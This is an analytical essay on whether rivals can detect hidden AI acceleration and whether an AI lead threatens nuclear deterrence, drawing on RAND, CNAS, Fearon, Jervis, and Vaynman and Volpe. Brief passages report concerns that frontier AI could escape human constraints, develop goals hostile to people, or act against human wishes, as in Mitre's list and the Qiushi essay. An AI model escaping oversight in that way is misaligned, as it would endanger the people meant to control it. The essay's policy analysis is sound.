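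Leaked figures can mislead too. A spy who stole only the pretraining losses of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3 would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 as the more capable model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to reason and act as an assistant, so lower is better. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 had 0.902, but o3 scored higher on the capability index, 149 to 137.

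**The share of research done by AI** exists only in a company's own records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a way to calculate it, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

A company could speed up its AI research by moving chips from customers to researchers, and its data centres would look the same from outside. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45, so doubling research computing alone would make progress about 1.37 times as fast. Tadepalli disputes METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's recent speedup. Anthropic had good reason to give researchers more computing power as AI made them more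 productive, and with this included, Tadepalli puts AI's own share below half.

Nuclear tests were easier to detect than advances in AI. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive debris from the air. Even then, some senior American officials needed further persuasion that the Soviets had tested a bomb. Iskander Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks the first superintelligence is unlikely to leave comparable physical evidence.

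The filters collected debris that proved the Soviet Union had a bomb, but they couldn't show how close it was to one before the test, a limit that comparisons with AI tend to skip. Nobody had correctly measured Soviet progress, and the test came years before American intelligence expected it. A state that watches a rival's AI research has the same difficulty measuring progress, and there may be no final test to confirm what the rival has achieved. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) allows that the arrival of AGI could be "neither discrete nor observable".

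### What governments can track

Britain's capacity is the best documented in Europe, and Negele and colleagues describe it as it stood in late 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced models, started with £100 million and has since been pledged £240 million more. It has wide access to leading American models for testing, and one of its teams tracks warning signs and briefs decision makers. The institute and its parent ministry together have at least 300 people working on AI policy and following the technology.

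Negele and colleagues conclude that continental European governments risk knowing less about AI than Britain's. The EU AI Office, which began with €46 million, has unusual legal powers to demand information from AI companies but no mandate for defence or national security. France has combined several existing bodies into a national institute that covers security. Germany has AI experts in many ministries but no comparable institute.

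These arrangements work because the companies cooperate or want to sell in Europe. A rival's laboratory has no such reason to let foreign testers see its internal models.

The U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can work on national security, but outside experts seem to think the government needs to do more. CNAS recommends a technically sophisticated way to track what goes into AGI and when models pass important thresholds. A CNAS report that 虎嗅网 carries in translation recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that much of the American economy's use of Chinese models is hard to track. Its report has a classified annex, so the government knows more than the public record shows.

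American planners have also rehearsed a crisis over AGI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* summarises six runs of an exercise that opens with US intelligence reports of a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Spending on that scale would probably show up in budgets and chip orders. If China instead sped up by running better algorithms on chips it already owned, US intelligence might never detect it.

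Little is publicly known about how the Chinese government tracks American AI. Its analysts have plenty of public material to read. For example, 机器之心 published its detailed account of Kaplan's statement at 6:35 the next morning, Beijing time. Chinese developers also learn a lot about released American models by distilling them, but how much Beijing knows about unreleased models depends on its spies.

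### Would spies see the rest?

Some security specialists think foreign intelligence services can already see much of what the laboratories hide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the supply chain for American AI infrastructure is highly exposed to espionage because data centres rely on key components made in China. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). Rehman says most of the people and machines behind American AI are outside secure government sites.

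An obvious way for a state to learn about a rival's AI research is through the rival's staff. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI technology while secretly working with Chinese firms. Researchers who change jobs legally also take their knowledge with them.

Hidden acceleration need not stay hidden, because one well-placed source could tell a foreign government more about a laboratory's progress than years of satellite pictures. A new algorithm may leave no physical trace, but an engineer can explain it in a conversation. An internal model's score is a single number, which a source can easily pass on.

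But such information goes out of date quickly. If a spy had reported Anthropic's best internal score in August, the figure would have been more than ten points too low by November. The information can also be hard to interpret. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only place the pace multiplier within a wide range. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. A spy would be unlikely to do as well. A government that wanted to threaten sabotage would also have to know where the crucial work was happening and how close it was to success.

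Nearly all the public evidence of espionage concerns Chinese spying on American companies. American spying on Chinese laboratories may be better hidden. But if the public evidence reflects the real balance, Beijing has a fairly good idea of how far ahead the Americans are, while Washington knows less about China's unreleased work and is more likely to be surprised.

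## Would a lead in AI threaten the survival of a nuclear-armed rival?

A lead in AI would probably not endanger a nuclear-armed rival that protects its weapons well. But the lead might weaken that protection for some years, and governments may fear more than the facts justify.

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, lets a weak state deter a much stronger one from conquering it. To gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, a state leading in AI would therefore have to find and destroy the rival's weapons, cut them off from the people who order their use, shoot down the warheads, or grow so rich that the weapons stopped mattering.

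### What a lead might make possible

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed five national security problems that AGI could cause. Mitre explained them to a US Senate subcommittee a month later in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). AGI might suddenly produce wonder weapons, shift the global balance of power, help nonexperts build weapons of mass destruction, or act on its own against human wishes, and the pursuit of it might make the world less stable. Only the wonder weapons and the shift in power would let one state use its lead against another. Terrorists with an engineered virus, or an AI system that nobody could switch off, would threaten the leading state as well as its rivals.

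Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is an AI system so good at finding weaknesses in a rival's computer defences that one surprise attack leaves the rival unable to strike back in cyberspace. The rival would still have its nuclear weapons, so a lead in AI would threaten its survival only if it gave the attacker a comparable ability to disable missiles, bombers and submarines.

Missile submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive by hiding. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how AI could help an enemy find them. Drones could watch launchers for long periods while algorithms combined data from many sensors, fast enough to follow a truck almost in real time. At sea, sensors at chokepoints such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could detect passing submarines, and AI could help decide where to search next.

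In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years past the point planners expected it to reach by the end of that boat's life. The tenfold figure is a supposition, and new sensors would still need to be built and tested at sea, which AI may not speed up nearly as much.

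An AI system might also break into the networks that carry launch orders. Rendall and colleagues also report the worry that AI could help a state build an impenetrable missile defence.

A shift in the balance of power would probably take longer. Mitre points to the history of military innovation, where adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it. AGI might favour forces that search over forces that hide, or many cheap weapons over a few precise ones. Faster economic growth would also let the leader pay for much larger forces than its rival could. In his CNAS report on AGI and the superpowers, Jacob Stokes doubts that any of this would happen automatically. A government would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to find them.

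### Why a disarming strike is so hard

The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not undo the effect of nuclear weapons on international politics. Citing the strategist Thomas Schelling, he notes that these weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that threat, an AI-equipped state would need to disarm its enemy in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence, and Fearon does not expect it to achieve either.

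A disarming strike has to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps must go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against the real target.

Suppose the defender has 100 launchers and the attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that no launcher survives is p^100, so p must be very close to 1 for the attacker to be likely to destroy them all.

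| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even at 99.9%, the attacker runs a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation. Without a real test, it can't know whether the true figure is 99.9% or 95%. AGI might improve the simulations, but Fearon points out that people would struggle to tell whether the new forecasts were better or badly misleading.

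The defender can also make the task harder quite cheaply. If it deploys nine convincing decoys for each of its 100 launchers, the attacker faces 1,000 targets, and even 500 weapons that never missed would destroy only about half of the real launchers. Random movement helps too. If a commander chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, nobody can reveal the route before the toss because it hasn't been chosen yet.

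Edward Geist, whose work Fearon relies on, goes further, arguing in a 2023 book that results in theoretical computer science rule out the sensor fusion a disarming strike would need. Sensor fusion means combining the reports of many sensors into one picture, which includes working out which reports come from the same object. With two sensors, a well-known algorithm finds the best way to pair the reports without trying every pairing, of which there are about 2.4 × 10^18 for 20 objects. With three or more sensors, no known method is fast in every case. Geist and Alvin Moon extended this kind of reasoning in a 2025 RAND paper on the limits that computational complexity and the laws of physics place on even superintelligent computers. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, RAND researchers explain that they hope to use such limits to design defences against a superintelligent attacker.

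However, the argument from complexity is incomplete. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that results of this kind mainly concern methods that must solve every case of a problem exactly. An attacker only needs a good enough answer for one rival's forces on one day. Software already finds excellent routes through tens of thousands of cities, although no known method can efficiently find the shortest route in every case. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, adds that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate reward.

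Missing information limits an attacker more firmly than a lack of computing power does, because no amount of computing can locate a submarine that has left no trace on any sensor. So Geist's case is strongest where the defender can hide well, and weaker where it assumes the attacker can't process what its sensors have already collected.

### Why a shield or a richer economy would not be enough

Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can multiply the objects the defence has to track. Warheads also don't have to travel by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. A badly frightened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, much as Ukraine smuggled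 drones deep into Russia in 2025 and used them against airfields. And if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could patrol Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai instead, where enemy hunters couldn't follow.

Fearon's main evidence for the claim about wealth is North Korea. It has a tiny economy, 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Kim Jong Un has not given them up, even though America has thousands more warheads. The case is imperfect evidence, because North Korea also avoided invasion for more than fifty years between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006, when it already had artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China. But it shows that a huge economic lead need not give a state much power over a small nuclear-armed one.

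Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may outbid a richer opponent. On this view, AGI could make the United States much wealthier than China without letting it dictate terms on anything that Beijing considers vital.

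The argument depends on AI having some limits. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI system that could brainwash a country's leaders. He compares some debates about AGI to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go, because participants answer every countermeasure by imagining another AI power. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't establish what AI's limits are.

### Where Fearon's reply is weakest

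Most of Fearon's countermeasures take time, and he accepts that speed could matter. A state can disperse its launchers in days and build decoys in months, but a new class of submarine takes a decade or more. An attacker could improve its tracking much sooner if it mainly needed software to make better use of existing sensors. But an attack that depended on new drones or missiles would also have to wait for factories to build them.

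The defender may not know that it needs to respond. During the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines with seabed microphones, and Moscow seems to have learned how well they worked largely from John Walker, an American sailor who began selling secrets in the late 1960s. Much quieter Soviet submarines arrived roughly a decade later. An AI system that found a pattern in old sonar recordings could make submarines similarly vulnerable for a time without the defender knowing, because there would be no new ship or antenna to notice.

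The table above assumes that launchers fail one at a time, but a successful cyber attack on the system that carries launch orders could disable them all at once. Fearon replies that states can separate these systems more rigorously from outside networks and protect radio orders with strong encryption and printed codes. He also notes that the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. But temporary damage could still last long enough for a strike, because a land-based missile needs only about half an hour to travel between continents. China has traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles and under tight central control, which lowers the risk of accidents but makes its forces more dependent on receiving orders.

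A lead could also improve a first strike without perfecting it. Suppose a state expected 20 of its warheads to survive an attack, and its rival's new tracking system cut that to two. Two warheads could still destroy two cities, and hardly any leader would accept that in peacetime. But a leader who thought nuclear war was coming anyway might prefer facing two to facing 20. Fearon considers a planned attack of this kind unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first, and he concedes that better first-strike prospects would add to that fear. Such gains would matter more against China, whose arsenal is much smaller than America's.

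Even successful countermeasures could make war more likely. A nuclear device hidden in a foreign city would look like preparation for an attack if anyone found it. Horowitz expects states to take greater risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they lose confidence in their second strike. They might plan to launch as soon as their sensors reported incoming missiles, authorize local commanders in advance to fire, or send nuclear weapons to sea on uncrewed vessels. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a malfunction. An automated system, or an officer used to trusting one, might have passed on the alarm. Horowitz also notes, more optimistically, that armed forces usually test critical systems strictly and that leaders don't want to lose control over whether to escalate.

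A state might also face serious losses short of conquest. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, or could help a state take marginal territory if it used AI first. He doubts that AI propaganda could persuade most of a population to adopt one view, and expects it to increase distrust and division instead. That would still worry a ruling party that regards loss of political control as the end of the state.

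Fearon is probably right that a lead in AI would not let one state safely conquer a well-armed nuclear rival. He is less convincing about the period before the rival has adapted, particularly if the rival can't tell how vulnerable it is.

### What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

Even if Fearon is right about everything, fear could still cause a war, because leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller of RAND makes this point in the same volume and lists four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to bring: offensive weapons that nobody can resist, invulnerable defences, explosive economic growth, and tools that can reprogram a rival's politics. A government that believed in even one of these might see a rival's lead as a threat to its survival, but it would still have to judge whether that threat justified an attack.

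A state could fear an AI-enabled first strike well before its rival is able to carry one out. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and found none who felt confident predicting AI's effects. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Horowitz describes periods of hype early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does, and the same may apply to how states see a rival's technology.

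Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins could mean that the winner gets richer or that it gains power over everyone else. ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that he used it on a visit to Ireland in September, when he was more concerned about losing the American lead than about calls for tighter checks on AI. He blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things he said wouldn't happen.

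Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new term on 29 September. The phrase can now refer to ordinary AI in American official documents, so a foreign analyst who takes it literally could mistake a routine software project for a bid for dominance.

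Trump sounded more cautious about AI in November. He told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that its risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist rules that stifled it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes him as saying that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account of the meeting gives little further detail.

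Xi has put more emphasis on control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he called in Shenzhen for AI to stay under human control. Three days earlier, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had published a much starker warning in an essay by Qing Yuan (2026) on the challenges of governing AI worldwide. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

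The essay is weaker evidence that Beijing fears an American victory. It warns most gravely about AI escaping everyone's control, not about a rival using AI to disarm China. Qing Yuan's complaints about foreign governments concern export controls and clubs that exclude poorer countries. The essay also says military AI leaves less time for decisions and an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website repeated the essay's proposals, which include firm safety limits and opposition to any country putting its own security above that of others. As jacquesthibs cautions, some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

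Other Chinese scholars and companies are less alarmed or more ambitious. In a reaction to the American name change summarised by ChinaTechNews, the scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that productivity gains from AI remain concentrated in the technology sector. The company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

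Stokes finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities but is not the central aim it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. Mueller suggests that Beijing might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. China's leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI system built by a private company. A government that held these views would have less reason to see an American lead as a threat to its survival.

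Still, public statements reveal little about private fears, and Beijing would gain nothing by announcing that its nuclear deterrent was in danger. China's rapid nuclear build-up suggests it may be worried that its nuclear forces might not survive a first strike. But satellite images had revealed large new fields of missile silos by 2021, well before the current alarm about superintelligence, so AI can't have been the original reason for the build-up.

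## Why is it hard to tell a defensive AI programme from an offensive one?

An AI research programme is hard to classify because the same models, chips and researchers can serve either defence or attack, and the government in charge may not decide which until the work is done. A cautious rival has to prepare for being attacked. Its precautions then look threatening to the first government, even if neither wants a war.

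### Jervis's four worlds

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of this trap, known as the security dilemma. The dilemma arises because no world government protects states from one another, so each has to protect itself. Jervis used two variables to explain why it is severe at some times and mild at others.

Jervis uses two variables, the offence-defence balance and distinguishability. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to take a rival's territory than to hold one's own. Jervis suggests a rough test of cost, which is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. He also asks whether a state does better with its existing forces by striking first or by waiting. Distinguishability is how well an outsider can tell weapons for defence from weapons for attack. Together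 the two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can't tell the two apart** | "Doubly dangerous": arming for safety looks like arming for attack, and it pays to strike first | The dilemma exists, but both sides can be fairly safe at once |
| **Outsiders can tell the two apart** | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; an aggressor's choice of weapons gives some warning | "Doubly stable": peaceful states can buy defences that frighten nobody |

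Jervis places most of history in the top right box. Forts and rivers usually favoured the defender, but the armies behind the forts could also attack. In 1914 Europe's generals believed they were in the top left box, where attackers would win quickly, so each army hurried to move before the others. They learned they were wrong only after the war had started, when the fighting settled into trenches.

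AI research almost certainly belongs in the top row, where offensive and defensive postures are hard to tell apart. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) uses low distinguishability to explain the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Kot uses the term slightly differently from Jervis, to mean how easily a state can separate a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. This is a different distinction because a military system may be purely defensive and a civilian one may help an attacker. An AI programme can be hard to classify both as civilian or military and as defensive or offensive.

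Writers disagree about whether AI favours attack or defence, and the answer probably varies by field. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that AI could favour attackers, for example by helping them invent new biological weapons. With nuclear weapons, defence may keep its advantage. Jervis counted the ability to retaliate as a kind of defence, because it makes attacking a state suicidal, and Fearon expects that ability to survive whatever AI can do. If he is right, defence has the advantage among the great powers, even though they cannot easily tell a defensive AI programme from an offensive one. Their fear then wastes a lot of money but need not end in war. But if their leaders believe that AI will soon find every submarine, they will behave as though attackers had the advantage. Some writers want to steer AI towards technologies that help defenders, though Rendall and colleagues say more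 research is needed on whether and how this could be done.

### Why automated research is an extreme case

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, use four signs to distinguish a military technology from its civilian counterparts: its physical form, how people develop it, how they deploy it, and how long it takes to convert from one use to the other. A warship is easy to distinguish on all four. It has heavy guns and armour, the shipyard builds it differently from a cargo ship, it sails with a fleet, and a civilian ship would take a long time to convert into one.

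It is hard to tell whether an automated AI laboratory is working on defence or offence. Outside observers can learn little from its data centre, and a model that will later plan air strikes may go through the same training as one that will plan deliveries. While the research continues, there is no deployed system to observe. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe also suggest that retraining could convert some civilian systems to military use in hours, whereas earlier conversions took months.

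The deeper difficulty is that automating AI research produces general ability. An observer who finds a missile factory knows roughly what to fear. A laboratory that has sped up its research can make progress on many problems, and its government can choose which ones afterwards. In OpenAI's scenario of rapid advances in undersea sensing, submarines become vulnerable because science as a whole has sped up. An inspector who looked for an anti-submarine project before then might find none, and officials might truthfully say that nobody was planning one.

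Sarah Kreps thinks defensive and offensive AI programmes will be hardest to tell apart before AGI arrives, and easier afterwards. Until then, a rival may be unable to find out what a programme is for because its purpose may not be settled yet.

### A system that finds software flaws

Suppose State A builds an AI system that finds flaws in software. Its purpose is defensive, because foreign hackers have broken into the networks of A's power companies and A wants to fix the flaws before the hackers return. State B, like most countries, runs much of the same software.

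When the system finds a flaw in software, A can tell the maker, who fixes it for everyone, including B. A can also quietly fix only its own computers, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into B's networks. Until an attack comes, B can't tell which of these last two A has chosen. Even a public fix meant to protect everyone can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and attack computers that haven't been updated. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Windows for years to spy on foreign targets. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, hackers published the agency's tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

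Whether such a system favours attack or defence depends on how good it is. Say the shared software has 100 serious flaws, and each state's system finds each one with probability p, independently of the other's. B can attack A through any flaw that B has found and A has not. The average number of these is

100 × p × (1 − p).

Suppose state A's software has 100 flaws, and A and its rival B each have an independent probability p of finding any one of them. A repairs the flaws it finds, and B can break in through any flaw that only B finds. On average, B has 9 ways in when p is 10%, 25 at 50%, 9 at 90% and about one at 99%. Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found the same pattern in a more general model of cyberattacks. But if A repairs only 70% of the flaws it finds, B still has about 30 ways in at 99%. Two competent analysts could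 therefore disagree about whether the same system belongs in the offensive or defensive column of Jervis's table, because one expects A to repair more of the flaws it finds.

B sees the same programme whether A means to defend itself or to attack. Each side might then respond as follows.

1. A scans its own networks and keeps the results secret, because a list of what the system finds would also show attackers what it misses.
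2. B hears about the system from a recruit or a leak. It can't see whether A is repairing flaws or storing them, so it builds a similar system at a closed site.
3. A takes B's secrecy as a sign that B is preparing an attack. It stops reporting flaws to software makers, since every report would help B, and breaks into B's networks to find out what B has.
4. B discovers the intruders. A hacker who can copy files can often delete them too, so B can't tell spying from preparation for sabotage. It plants hidden access in A's power grid as insurance.
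5. A finds the access. Foreign hackers are in its power companies again, which is what it feared at the start.

A's evidence was quite weak. Suppose A initially saw a 20% chance that B had hostile intent, and thought a hostile state would act secretively 90% of the time and a frightened one 60% of the time. One secretive act should raise A's estimate to 27%. Three such acts would raise it to 46% if they were independent evidence, but they aren't, because B did all three out of the same fear of A's programme. An analyst who treats them as independent will count that fear three times. A may also not realise that its own programme frightened B, since it knows the programme is defensive and may assume that B knows this too.

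### Private laboratories as arms of the state

A state also has to decide whose programme it is looking at. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao studied the Chinese military's reaction in more than 11,000 of its publications. Xiao estimated how much the military would have written about AI without AlphaGo by using the synthetic control method, which combines data series the event did not affect into one that matched the military's AI publications before it. After AlphaGo, those publications increased significantly. Xiao also read what the writers said and found that they took DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power.

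Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote Xiao's conclusion that these writers saw private firms' capabilities as "an extension of state capabilities". They drew this lesson about American state power from AlphaGo, a board-game program with no military purpose, built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by an American company. Some of their other lessons concerned war. Lawfare's analysis of the reaction discusses a future in which battles move at machine speed and keeping people in the loop becomes a liability.

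Military researchers have reason to talk up a foreign threat, since doing so helps them get funding, and a count of their articles doesn't show what China's leaders believed. Still, the leadership was paying attention to AI soon afterwards. China Brief (2025) cites the State Council's July 2017 plan, which set AI that generalises well as a research target, and a Politburo study session in October 2018 at which Xi Jinping urged scientists to strengthen basic theory. It calls the session one of the first times China's top leaders explicitly treated AI as a strategic lever for national power. The timing fits Xiao's account, though other events could also have prompted this attention.

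A Chinese analyst today would have better evidence than a game of Go that American AI companies are tied to US national security work. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had already put a Claude model in a top-secret government environment to help officials study nuclear risks. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* introduces Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, as a former White House official who coordinated the Biden administration's strategies for technology competition with China.

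The same analyst could also find evidence that the laboratories are independent of the American state. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI, after thousands of its staff protested. A government ministry could not have withdrawn in that way. But Patell and Guest point out that a firm can stay independent and still sell its best work to the government, as ordinary defence contractors do. The analyst would be wrong to think that the state runs the laboratories, but the state might still be able to use much of what they make.

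### Why inspection could make things worse

The obvious remedy is to let the rival inspect the programme. Vaynman and Volpe have a theory of why inspection works for some technologies and not for others, and in 2023 they compared 24 kinds of weapons technology and the attempts to limit them. When outsiders can't tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, inspectors have to see more. But inspectors will also pick up more secrets the more widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology, a property Vaynman and Volpe call integration.

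The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on missile limits once missiles could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles as for its space programme. The United States, which wanted to freeze missile numbers, insisted on inspecting both missile and space sites, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in buried silos while space rockets still stood on open pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

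Civilian and military nuclear plants remained hard to tell apart, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. But nuclear plants have few uses and are separate from the rest of the economy, so an inspector learns little about tanks or aircraft by visiting one. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which gave the Soviets less reason to attack.

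The United States and the Soviet Union held talks on banning anti-satellite weapons but never agreed on a ban. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the late 1970s both countries used satellites for many purposes. During the talks, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to enforce a ban could reveal too much.

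Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control, along with other technologies that are widely used and whose uses are hard to tell apart. The only agreement they found in this zone was the convention against biological weapons, which has no reliable way of detecting cheating. An inspector would probably need a large model's algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it to establish what it is for, and would learn a good deal about how to build one.

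### A cartel to mark military AI

In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose making weapons that use AI easier to recognise, instead of trying to control AI itself. Governments made choices, often for other reasons, that caused missiles and space rockets to look different, and they could do the same with AI. A cartel of leading states and companies would set the rules. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips and separate networks, and give reasons for their decisions that an auditor could follow. Members would supply military AI only to countries that accepted these standards. One model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports of nuclear technology. It began partly to keep competition between exporters fair.

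Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join out of self-interest, as companies in other industries have done. Certified sustainable timber sells for more. American chemical firms supported the treaty against chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Diamond traders benefit from a certification scheme in which 86 countries provide the customs checks. AI companies might likewise accept the rules to win government contracts and avoid being shut out.

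This is plausible within one country, since the Pentagon can tell its suppliers what to build. The threat of exclusion is much weaker between rivals. American and Chinese laboratories don't sell to the other country's military, so neither group would lose a military customer, whereas the chemical firms risked losing a world market.

Governments would also have to want their weapons to be visible. Vaynman and Volpe argue that visible weapons help deter enemies and leave room for later agreements. A state can parade a missile and still use it afterwards, but if it shows a rival the software flaw it plans to exploit, the rival will fix the flaw.

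Cheating is a harder problem. Honest governments would mark their military systems but a dishonest one would not, so an unmarked system could be either civilian or a violation. An inspector would have to look inside the system to find out, which puts the inspector back in the dead zone.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their cartel requires any secret lead to be short, the advantage from cheating to be small, and the rules to keep companies' private information from being exposed. They also assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time and that breakthroughs will mostly be public. Hidden acceleration undermines nearly all of these conditions, since it can widen a lead quickly while the best models stay out of sight. The cartel could still usefully make armed drones and missiles easier to recognise, but it would do little about a laboratory whose work has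 no military form yet.

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe also suggested that states might do better to agree on behaviour than on technology, for example by banning certain attacks without restricting the tools. Nobody would have to inspect a model, but a state could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

### The case that some programmes are plainly aggressive

Some analysts think this argument overstates the role of misunderstanding. *Superpowers and AGI* was fairly measured about Chinese ambitions, but another CNAS report, *Red Lines* (2026), says the Chinese Communist Party erases the boundaries between state, army and private business and treats advanced AI as a tool of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. It counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. On this view, if American leaders treat China's programme as self-defence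 driven by fear, they will hold back while China gets ahead.

There is plenty of evidence that Chinese civilian AI reaches the army. A Reuters review of patents, tenders and research papers, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), found that the Chinese military was seeking AI to analyse satellite and drone images quickly. In November 2024 the military invited bids for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, though Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone supplied them. State media had already shown armed robot dogs made by Unitree in military drills. According to Defense One (2025), Chinese commentators celebrated DeepSeek's model for its possible military uses as well as its commercial success.

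This integration doesn't show aggression. The American army also buys from private AI companies, and Chinese military writers have drawn the same conclusion about Google that *Red Lines* draws about Chinese firms. Rendall and colleagues add that China's AI effort lacks the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely to people and firms associated with the United States. Some of them have a commercial interest in the story, because fear of China helps them argue against regulation.

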